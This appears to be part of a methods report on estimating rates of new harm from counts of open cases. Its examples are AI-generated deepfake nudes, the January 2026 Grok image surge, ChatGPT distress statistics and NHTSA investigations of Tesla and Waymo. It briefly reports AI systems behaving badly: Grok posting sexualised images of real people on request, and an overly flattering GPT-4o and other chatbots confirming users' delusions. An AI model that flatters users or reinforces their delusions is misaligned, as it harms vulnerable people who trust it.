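A value of μ can also go out of date. Suppose that people upload 1,000 fake images a day and each stays online for 10 days on average, so 10,000 are live. Platforms then start removing images faster, and the mean falls to 2 days. Uploads stay the same, but the live count settles at 2,000. An analyst who still divides by 10 gets 200 new images a day and reports an 80 percent fall in new harm. If uploads had doubled, the live count would have settled at 4,000, and the analyst would have reported a 60 percent fall.

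Switching to the new mean immediately causes the opposite error, because the live count takes time to adjust. The next table assumes exponential lifetimes, faster removal of both old and new images, and a constant true rate of 1,000 a day.

| Days after the change | Live images | Estimate per day, dividing by 10 | Estimate per day, dividing by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4,943 | 494 | 2,472 |
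| 7 | 2,242 | 224 | 1,121 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the platforms sped up removals only for new uploads, the live count would take much longer to adjust. After a week about 6,900 images would still be live, and dividing by 2 would give almost 3,500 a day. Adding removals to the change in the live count, as in the constructed register, would give the right rate throughout.

One company's slow removals also changed the trend in a live count during the 2007 study. Moore and Clayton tracked web addresses belonging to one criminal group, the "rock-phish" gang. The number of live addresses rose through March and then fell. They attribute this mainly to a large batch of Hong Kong addresses that the gang had bought from a single registrar, which was slow to remove them.

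The analyst's 80 percent is wrong as a measure of new uploads, but faster removal does reduce harm. From a small sample of sites, Moore and Clayton estimated that a phishing site deceives about 18 people if it is removed within a day of being reported, and another 8 for each further day. By that estimate, a site that lasts 10 days deceives 90 people and one that lasts 2 days deceives 26. If we count defrauded people as cases instead of pages, cutting the lifetime from 10 days to 2 reduces new cases by 71 percent, even if criminals set up as many pages as before.

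### The Take It Down Act

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), signed on 19 May 2025, aims to shorten the time that intimate images shared without consent stay online. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which include images made with AI. Platforms had one year to set up a process for removal requests. They must remove an image as soon as possible and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) warned of possible civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

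The 48 hours start when the platform receives the request, not when the image is uploaded. The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, must make the request and include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that it is not consensual, and contact details. If a woman discovers a fake image a month after it was uploaded and reports it that day, the platform can meet the deadline even if the image stays online for 32 days.

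The effect on μ therefore depends on how soon victims find the images. If victims take 8 days on average to send a request and platforms used to take another 10 to act on it, the mean time online was 18 days. Cutting the platforms' time to 2 days, an 80 percent reduction, lowers the mean to 10 days, so the live count falls by only 44 percent.

Images that nobody reports reduce the effect further. Suppose people upload 1,000 images a day. Before the law, 60 percent of them stayed up for 10 days, and now they stay up for 2. Nobody reports the other 40 percent, which stay up for 100 days both before and after. The mean time online falls from 46 days to 41.2, and the live count falls from 46,000 to 41,200, a drop of about 10 percent. But the median time falls from 10 days to 2. An analyst who divided the live count by the median would estimate 4,600 new images a day before the law and 20,600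 after it, although the true rate was always 1,000.

So far, evidence about compliance mostly covers how people can request removal, not how quickly platforms act. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report deepfake nudes on all but one, Apple's App Store. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, because the companies appeared to lack a removal process. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. Reports from these people could reveal missed deadlines, but not the mean removal time.

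An experiment from before the deadline shows how much removal times can depend on the type of request. In 2024, researchers posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people on X and reported half as copyright violations and half under the platform's policy on nonconsensual nudity. Hindi (2026) of the University of Michigan writes that X removed the images reported for copyright far faster. According to Techopedia, all 25 were gone within 25 hours, while all 25 reported as nonconsensual nudity were still up after three weeks.

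The durations of those remaining 25 images are censored, because the researchers know only that they exceed three weeks. Counting each as three weeks, and each copyright case as zero, gives a lower bound of 10.5 days on the mean for all 50. An analyst who averaged only the removed images would use about a day or less for μ and overestimate the rate of new images at least tenfold.

Platforms could supply much better figures. The FTC suggests giving each request a number and sending victims status updates, which would create a log of when requests arrive and when images come down. If the log also included upload times, it would show how long victims take to find an image and how long the platform takes to remove it. On the day the duty took effect, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to cover the law in their transparency reports.

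Removal totals would need checking before anyone used them to count new harms. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline and the threat of fines encourage platforms to remove whatever people report. If platforms also take down consensual or lawful images, their totals will include cases that weren't harms.

Law enforcement can also end many cases at once. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (June 2026) described the US seizure of domains that had published such images. The live count drops on the day of a seizure, even if people keep making images at the same rate and post them elsewhere.

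### The Grok images of January 2026

The best-known recent figure for deepfake images is a rate of new images that a researcher counted directly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter photos. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

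The estimate of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, and appeared on 7 January in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Oh analysed the images that the Grok account posted during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted those that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The calculation does not use removal times. The fuller text in The Star (2026), a Malaysian newspaper, does not explain how Oh classified the images. It adds that the other top five websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour over the same period, so both figures are rates of new images.

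Later accounts have obscured where the figure of 6,700 came from. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, credit it to the nonprofit AI Forensics and describe it as the peak rate. But AI Forensics' January report covered an earlier period, 25 December to 1 January, and found that 53 percent of the images in its sample showed people in minimal attire. Larger counts also make it doubtful that 6,700 was the peak.

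*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked some of the results by hand, and estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65 percent as sexualised.

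| Count | Period | What it includes | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 |
| *New York Times* | 31 December–8 January | sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | sexualised images of men, women and children | 11,400 |

Chance explains little of the gap between 41 and 65 percent, since a random sample of 20,000 has a sampling error of less than one percentage point. Definitions explain more of it, because CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the *Times* aimed for a conservative figure.

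An estimate based on only some of the posts could have been much lower. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, while CCDH's average was 190 a minute. Some of the difference arose because the surge was only beginning that day, but Copyleaks also called its own estimate conservative.

A later scan for images still online would have found far fewer images than these counts. Suppose that Grok posted 200,000 sexualised images a day for nine days and none before or after, and that the images had exponentially distributed lifetimes averaging 10 days. A week after the surge ended, 589,000 would still be online. Dividing by the average lifetime gives an estimate of 59,000 new images a day, but the true rate was 200,000 during the surge and zero on the day of the scan.

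The live images would still give a minimum for Grok's total output. Posts on X also carry dates, so the weighting by start date from the constructed register could recover the daily output. This would require knowing what share of each day's images was still online. If X had deleted many images in a single purge, an assumed average lifetime would give the wrong weights.

In CCDH's sample of 101 sexualised images of children, 29 percent were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A scan on that day would have found about 29 of the 101. CCDH could calculate this share only because it had a list that included the images that were no longer accessible. The figure is a poor guide to images of adults, which X may have removed more slowly. One 23-year-old woman reported altered photos of herself from New Year's Day, and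 they were still up when Bloomberg published its story.

Restrictions on Grok changed the rate at which new images appeared. X limited image creation to some paying users on 8 January and later blocked requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. The total number of images had also dropped, so the rate of new sexualised images fell by a larger proportion than their share did. These figures exclude images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, where the restrictions did not apply.

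### Copies and re-uploads

The OECD's incident monitor has a single entry for this episode, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which covers around 3 million images. A case could be the whole episode, one image, one upload of that image, or one victim. Any of these definitions works if it applies to both P and μ.

Suppose that people create 10 new images a day, and that someone re-uploads each one whenever a platform removes it, for five uploads in total. Each upload lasts 2 days, so 100 are live at a time. Dividing 100 by 2 gives 50 uploads a day, but it would be a mistake to report these as 50 new images. Dividing 100 by the 10 days that each image stays online in total gives the correct figure of 10 new images a day.

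Copies that are online at the same time cause a different problem. If ten copies of each image go up at once and have exponential lifetimes averaging 2 days, the last one disappears after 5.9 days on average. With 10 new images a day, a scan would find an average of 200 live copies of 59 different images. Dividing the 200 copies by 5.9 days gives 34 a day, but the actual rates are 10 new images and 100 new copies a day.

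Researchers need a rule for grouping copies into cases. Moore and Clayton treated two reports of ordinary phishing sites as the same case if they had the same domain, imitated the same bank and reached PhishTank within two days of each other. The choice of rule mattered a lot for the rock-phish gang, which varied the addresses in its emails to evade filters. The 18,680 reports of its sites involved only 421 domains. Those domains lasted 95 hours on average, while the hijacked computers behind them lasted 172.

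Grouping images is harder, because people crop and edit them. The Take It Down Act only requires platforms to look for known identical copies, so an altered version may need a new request and would then appear as a new case in a log of requests. Counting victims avoids this, but one person can appear in many items. According to Conger and colleagues, the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its height in 2023, or about 11 per person. To estimate the rate at which such a site affects new people, a regulator would have to count the people who appear in live videos and divide by the mean time from a person's first video to the removal of their last one.

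## ChatGPT users in distress: a weekly share with no start or end dates

Unlike fake images and scam pages, distress among chatbot users leaves no public trace, so outsiders depend on what companies publish. The best-known figures, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), give the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of distress in a given week, but not when the distress began or ended. An open case here is a person having an episode of such distress.

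### What OpenAI published

OpenAI gave separate estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that chief executive Sam Altman had announced.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
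| heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To find these signs, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and a detection system flagged conversations that seemed to match. The company warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly alter the results. It expects to revise its methods, so later figures may not be comparable.

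One person can show several signs, so the number of people with at least one is between 1.2 million, if the categories overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), Patient Safety Learning's *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis or suicidal thoughts*, and Gomez and colleagues all wrongly include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07 percent. The combined share must be at least 0.15 percent, since suicidal planning alone reaches that level. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* correctly keeps the two categories apart.

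In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new shares of users in distress. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a review, applied the old shares to the new total to get 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania. The increase of 70,000 over the earlier estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the share stayed the same.

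### Why the weekly share is not a snapshot

OpenAI's figure is a period prevalence, the share of users affected at any time during a week. A snapshot counts only people in distress at one moment, whereas this figure includes both someone whose episode ended on Monday and someone whose episode began on Friday. It also includes people whose distress began months earlier, so it isn't a rate of new cases.

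In a steady state, λμ cases are already open when a window of length w begins, and another λw start before it ends. If every affected person shows signs during the part of their episode that falls within the window, the average number seen is

N = λμ + λw = λ(μ + w).

The rate of new cases is therefore N/(μ + w). The next table applies this formula to the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

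| Mean duration of an episode | New cases per week | Open at any one moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 490,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 week | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| 4 weeks | 112,000 | 448,000 |
| 26 weeks | 21,000 | 539,000 |
| 52 weeks | 11,000 | 549,000 |

The same weekly share could mean 11,000 or 490,000 new cases a week, depending on how long episodes last, which OpenAI has not published. Treating the 560,000 as a snapshot and dividing by the mean duration μ alone would double the estimate of new cases if episodes last a week, but would raise it by only 4 percent if they last 26 weeks.

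Adding up weekly counts makes the problem worse, because it counts the same episode repeatedly. Over a year, 52 counts of 560,000 add up to 29 million. A one-week episode appears in two of those counts on average, and a 26-week episode appears in 27, so the 29 million could come from 14.6 million one-week episodes or 1.1 million 26-week episodes. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up OpenAI's weekly share for suicidal planning in a similar way to estimate yearly numbers of conversations. They acknowledge that they may have counted conversations lasting more than a week several times.

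OpenAI could solve much of this by publishing the share for windows of two different lengths. The number already open is the same in both, so subtracting one count from the other removes μ:

λ = (N₂ − N₁)/(w₂ − w₁).

If episodes last a week on average and 40,000 begin each day, 320,000 people have an episode during a one-day window and 560,000 during a seven-day window. Dividing the difference of 240,000 by the six extra days gives 40,000 new episodes a day. If episodes lasted 26 weeks and the seven-day count were still 560,000, the one-day count would be about 542,000, and the same calculation would give about 3,000 a day.

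This works only if people show signs in both windows. Someone who is unwell for months might discuss it with ChatGPT only once a week. A daily count would then miss six in seven of the people with 26-week episodes, and the calculation would give about 80,000 new cases a day instead of 3,000. Comparing a month with a quarter would reduce this error, since few people with long episodes would go a month without showing signs.

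### Evidence on how long episodes last

Some evidence on duration comes from *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. A support group collected the reports between August 2025 and February 2026, and clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions. In the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of 4 months, and the middle half ranged from 1.5 to 9 months.

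If the episodes in OpenAI's count had a mean duration of 4 months, there would be about 30,000 new cases a week. A mean of 1.5 months would give 74,000, and a mean of 9 months 14,000. But a few very long episodes could make the mean much longer than the median. At least 30 people still had symptoms when the report was made, so any durations given for them are censored. On the other hand, people whose distress passed within days had less reason to contact a support group, and OpenAI's system may flag many of them.

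The reports also cast doubt on the steady-state assumption. Of the 86 that gave an onset date, most gave one between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that an April update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and that month ChatGPT also became able to remember earlier conversations. If these changes caused a surge in new cases, the October share would include people who fell ill months earlier. The timing of the survey could also explain part of the pattern, because someone who became unwell in January 2026 had little time to report it.

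### Relapses and people who leave

The rate λ counts episodes, so a person who recovers and relapses adds two cases. *Prescription psychostimulants, atomoxetine and the risk of psychosis in adults*, a Swedish study, shows how often this can happen in a high-risk group. The study covered 3,770 adults with a history of psychosis, from a year before they started taking a stimulant or atomoxetine until a year after. Hospitals admitted 753 of them for psychosis, 246 of them at least three times. The 753 people had at least 1,452 admissions in total, so counting each admission as a new patient would nearly double the number of people reported.

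Researchers also need a rule for when a relapse begins. A user who shows signs in the first, third and fifth weeks of a five-week period could have had three one-week episodes or one five-week episode. Either definition works if researchers use it for both λ and μ, but a clinical estimate of 26 weeks would not fit a count that starts a new case after every week without signs.

People can also drop out of OpenAI's count before they recover, because they switch to another chatbot, go into hospital, die or stop using ChatGPT for some other reason. Four of the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied described a death by suicide. The formula should therefore use the time a person remains visible in ChatGPT. If episodes last 26 weeks but people leave after 4 weeks on average, the correct estimate is 112,000 new cases a week. An analyst who used the clinical duration would get 21,000.

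### False positives

When a condition is rare, most of the people flagged can be false positives even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose that OpenAI's system wrongly flags one in every 2,000 unaffected users as showing signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million users, that would produce 400,000 false positives, or 71 percent of the 560,000 users flagged. The other 160,000 would be real cases. If the system detects 80 percent of real cases, the true total would be 200,000.

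OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it doesn't publish its rates of false positives or missed cases. Finding missed cases would require checking a sample of unflagged conversations, much as hospital auditors re-examine patients whom surveyors recorded as uninfected.

Even clinicians would disagree about some conversations. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, pairs of raters with clinical experience agreed 71 percent of the time on whether delusions were present in the reports they judged (kappa = 0.52). Those reports were brief accounts written afterwards, so raters with full transcripts might agree more often.

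### A growing user base

ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and 850 million that December, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. At that pace the number doubles about every seven months. If new cases grew at the same pace and episodes had exponentially distributed durations averaging 26 weeks, 560,000 people in a week would mean about 32,000 new cases a week. The steady-state formula gives 21,000, which is 35 percent too low. For one-week episodes the error would be only about 1 percent.

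Growth also brings in people who were already unwell. If someone who has had delusions for a year opens a ChatGPT account, they newly appear in the count, but their episode isn't new. A company that dated each case from its first flagged conversation would overstate the number of new episodes, especially while many people were joining.

### Distress that would have occurred without AI

OpenAI's shares include every user who shows signs of distress, whatever the cause. The company points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some in crisis. To estimate how many cases AI causes, a researcher has to subtract the number that would have occurred anyway.

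The result is very sensitive to that background number. Suppose 21,000 episodes begin each week, each lasting 26 weeks, and we estimate that 15,000 of them would have occurred without ChatGPT. We would then attribute the other 6,000 to AI. If the true background is 18,000, only 3,000 are due to AI, so underestimating the background by one-sixth doubles the estimate of harm. The rate for the general population might be a poor substitute for the background rate among ChatGPT users, because people who are already struggling may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

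Hospital records offer some evidence about the role of chatbots in individual cases. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, including 17 for whom it was a first psychotic episode.

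The team classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and as a "catalyst" of new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. In the formula, a chatbot that triggers psychosis raises λ by adding a new case, while one that prolongs an existing episode raises μ. If chatbots lengthened episodes from 20 weeks to 26 without causing new ones, the weekly count would rise by 29 percent.

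The cause of an individual case can be hard to determine. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drug use had induced the episode, so counting it as a new case caused by AI would be wrong, but the chatbot may have made it worse.

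Bergson and colleagues' hospital figure of 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, covers more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.07 percent covers one week. The two are therefore not comparable, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's. If episodes last 26 weeks and the rate was steady, the 28 patients correspond to about 4 in any one week, or 0.002 percent, about 40 times lower than OpenAI's share. The populations also differ, and OpenAI counts signs of psychosis whether or not they are linked to AI, while the hospital team counted only patients whose notes mentioned harmful chatbot use.

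### A share of conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures about conversations instead of people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that aren't their own or act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the severity of the rest.

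Severe potential for distorting a person's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. The team also found evidence of actual harm from distorted beliefs, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048 percent of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people may never return to tell Claude what happened.

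The 0.076 percent looks close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent, but the units are different. Suppose that 100,000 people have an average of ten conversations each in a week, and that 760 of the million conversations are severe. If each involves a different person, 0.76 percent of people are affected. If a few heavy users have 20 severe conversations each, only 38 people are affected, or 0.038 percent. In general,

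share of people = share of conversations × conversations per user ÷ severe conversations per affected user.

OpenAI reports signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users but only 0.01 percent of messages, so the choice of unit makes a large difference. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not work out how many people their share represented or see whether someone's distorted beliefs lasted a day or a year.

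They also report that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from a different set of conversations, in which users chose to give feedback. It could reflect a change in who gives feedback, and the authors say they don't know the cause.

### Harms as standing conditions

Gomez and colleagues argue that rules designed for separate incidents do not suit psychological harm from chatbots. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents, including a cyberattack, deepfakes and this kind of psychological harm. The criteria worked well for incidents with a clear beginning and a traceable chain of events. But in the psychological harm case, no single conversation was serious enough to trigger a response, and nobody could say whether a particular person would have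 come to harm without the chatbot.

Grouping many conversations into one incident solved part of the problem, and the team then classed the harm as needing a response under its rules. That outcome depended on judgment, because the rules require a severity of at least 4 out of 5, and the paper says that no single category of harm reached 4 on the scale's written descriptions. The team chose the incidents and applied the criteria itself, so the test is better as an illustration of the difficulty than as a measure of how often it arises.

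They call such harms "standing conditions", meaning mild harms that continue across large populations with no distinct start or resolution and no single incident to isolate. A rule based on whether harm is spreading across borders would always be satisfied. Regulators would receive either constant alerts, which would be useless, or none.

The team proposes instead to monitor against tolerances, as banks do when they compare fraud losses with a normal level and report only an unusual rise. Companies would first agree on common definitions, since OpenAI's "signs of psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" cover different things. They would then take continuous measurements instead of publishing occasional studies, and someone would set thresholds for a sudden spike or a sustained increase. The team warns that without agreed definitions and data, each developer would choose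 its own baseline.

Tolerances can be set without knowing λ, but how soon a rise in new cases breaches them still depends on how long episodes last. Suppose the limit is 25 percent above the normal weekly count, and new cases suddenly double. If episodes last a week on average, the count rises by 50 percent in the first week and exceeds the limit immediately. If durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of 26 weeks, the count stays within the limit for the first seven weeks, because most of the people counted became unwell before the change. A threshold on first-time cases would be breached much sooner.

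### Following individual users

A harm can be constantly present in a population even though each person's episode begins and ends. Chronic diseases are also always present, and epidemiologists still measure how many people develop them each year. The argument about standing conditions therefore applies more to incident rules and company totals than to the rate of new cases.

The start of an episode is hard to define. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper that Morrin co-wrote, describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and says that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Psychiatric researchers have the same problem with depression, so they assess people repeatedly with a standard questionnaire and date the onset to the first score above a threshold. Recovery can be defined in a similar way, for example as eight weeks below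 the threshold.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) outlines a study of this kind. It would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression and track their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app records. An episode would begin when someone scored at least 11 on a depression questionnaire for adolescents or received a clinical diagnosis. Participants who rarely use chatbots would supply the background rate, although researchers would have to adjust for differences such as earlier mental health and social media use. According to the paper, no long-term study had linked AI use to health outcomes in this way as of April 2026.

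A modest study that followed 10,000 representative users for a year could narrow the range for psychosis and mania. If 280,000 new cases begin each week among 800 million users, about 180 of the 10,000 would have a new episode that year. If 21,000 begin each week, about 13 would. The study could easily distinguish the two rates, but measuring how many of those 13 cases were due to AI would take a much larger group.

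The people most at risk may be the hardest to follow, because someone in a delusional episode may refuse to take part, drop out or not realise that they are unwell. Among the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by relatives, partners and friends than in those by the affected people. Researchers could ask each participant to name someone who can report changes in their behaviour, and to consent to a check of their medical records if they stop responding.

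## US investigations of automated driving: when an agency decides that a case is closed

Each investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a public opening date and eventually a closing date. OpenAI's weekly figures and the AI Incident Database have neither. But officials choose both dates, and a dangerous fault may begin years before the investigation opens and end long before or after it closes.

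In this section, an open case is an investigation that NHTSA has opened but not yet closed. Estimates of harm based on open cases can have closure bias, which occurs when cases close earlier or later than the harms end, or when the estimate uses durations from closed cases only.

### How NHTSA opens and closes an investigation

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for safety defects in vehicles on the road. The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited this work in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). Staff group complaints and manufacturers' data into "issues", score each issue for frequency and severity, and bring the most pressing ones to a weekly meeting. The office's director then decides whether to open an investigation.

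An NHTSA investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff ask the manufacturer for information. If they are still concerned, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which includes inspections and tests. A recall query checks whether an earlier recall covered the right vehicles and fixed the fault. An audit query checks whether a company has met its reporting duties. The public can also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA opens a file while it decides whether to grant the petition.

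NHTSA can close an investigation because the manufacturer recalls the vehicles, because the evidence of danger is weak, or because another investigation replaces it. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, collected documents on 577 investigations that NHTSA closed between January 2009 and May 2021. Of these, 309 led to at least one recall and 268 led to none. When NHTSA upgrades an investigation, it closes one file and opens another about the same defect, so a count of defects has to treat the two files as one.

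The number of new investigations is a poor guide to the number of new harms. One investigation may cover a single crash, while the average investigation in Damavandi and Astvansh's data began with 306 complaints to NHTSA and the manufacturer. The number also depends on what the agency chooses to pursue. The inspector general found that the staff of NHTSA's investigations office grew from 54 to 88 between 2016 and 2021, but the office opened about as many preliminary evaluations a year as before (17, compared with 18). In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, many of which manufacturers began before NHTSA opened any investigation.

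Investigations also open late, and half of those in the same data began more than 567 days after the first complaint. In September 2021 the office had 182 issues under review that a count of open investigations would leave out, because they were not yet investigations. The inspector general examined the ten with the highest priority scores, which were 771 days old on average.

### Investigations of Tesla and Waymo

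The next table lists the main investigations of automation in Tesla's cars, whose drivers must supervise them, and in Waymo's driverless taxis.

| Subject | Opened | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot: crashes into stopped emergency vehicles | August 2021 | upgraded June 2022; closed April 2024 after a recall, with a recall query opened the same month |
| Tesla: unexpected braking | 2022 | closed July 2026 |
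| Waymo: collisions and traffic violations | May 2024 | closed July 2025 after recalls |
| Tesla's self-driving feature: poor visibility | October 2024 | upgraded in spring 2026 |
| Tesla's self-driving feature: traffic violations | 2025 | began with 58 incidents |
| Waymo: passing stopped school buses | October 2025 | recall in December 2025; recall query opened November 2026 |
| Waymo: child struck near a school | early 2026 | began with one crash |

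The upgraded Tesla investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). It is formally a new case, but the problem dates from 2024 or earlier. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a privately run copy of the agency's list, shows that the original evaluation opened on 17 October 2024 and is now closed. It would be wrong to treat this closure as the end of the harm.

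The school bus investigation shows that a single case can have many end dates. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that was unloading children. CBT News reports that NHTSA acted after video of the incident appeared. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, 25 days after the incident. It knew of one incident then but judged that others were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

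Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November, and filed a recall on 10 December. More incidents followed in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and the NTSB, a separate federal agency that investigates transport accidents, began its own inquiry. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, noting that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will use the query to examine whether the update was adequate. NHTSA closed the earlier evaluation and replaced it with the query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

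This case lasted 31 days from the opening of the first file if it ended with the software update, and 385 days if it ended when NHTSA replaced the file. If the case is defined as the underlying problem, it may not be over. Because the NTSB also opened an inquiry, a researcher who adds up both agencies' open files would count some incidents twice.

### Files that stay open after the harm ends

NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas stayed open long after most reports had stopped. Tesla released a software update in early 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation began to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), an item on a Chinese news site. NHTSA closed the investigation on 2 July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000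 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If we regard the harm as nearly over by the end of 2024, the case stayed open for about 18 months after that.

Suppose that every file opens when a harm begins and stays open for an average of L after the harm ends. In a steady state the number of open files is

P = λ(μ + L),

where μ is the mean duration of the harm. Dividing by μ alone gives λ(1 + L/μ), which is too high by a factor of 1 + L/μ. If harms last six months and files stay open for another 12, the estimate is three times the true rate.

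NHTSA sometimes keeps a file open to oversee a legal order or to check that a recall has worked, as it explained in its reply to the inspector general. Damavandi and Astvansh found that recalls usually came before the investigation closed, by an average of 164 days according to their table, although their text gives 104. Suppose a typical file is open for 320 days and the recall comes 164 days before it closes. An analyst who divided the number of open files by the 156 days up to the recall would get about twice the true rate. Using 156 days would also treat the recall as the end of the harm, although owners may not yet have had their cars repaired.

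If files close before harms end, as may have happened with the school buses, L is negative. If harms last 12 months and files close nine months after the harm begins, L is −3 months and the estimate is 25 percent too low. Opening files late also shortens the time they are open. If each file opens a time R after the harm begins, but always before it ends, the count becomes λ(μ − R + L). The two errors cancel when R equals L, but there is no reason to expect that.

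Dividing the open count by the mean time a file is open avoids these errors, but the result is the rate of new files. To turn it into a rate of new harms, a researcher would also need to know how many harms lead to a file.

### Clearing a backlog

An agency can also reduce its count of open cases without any change in harm, by closing many old files at once. As of April 2026, RecallCheck still listed as open an engineering analysis that NHTSA began in April 2018 into air bag faults in a Volkswagen hybrid, though RecallCheck's data is a copy and may be out of date. Closing such a file would probably provide little information about how many new faults are appearing.

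Suppose an agency opens 36 files a year and each stays open for two years on average, so 72 are open. One week the staff close 30 files about problems that ended long ago. The open count drops to 42, and dividing by two years gives an estimate of 21 new files a year, which is 42 percent below the true rate of 36. If durations are exponentially distributed, about 54 files are open a year later and the estimate is still only 27 a year.

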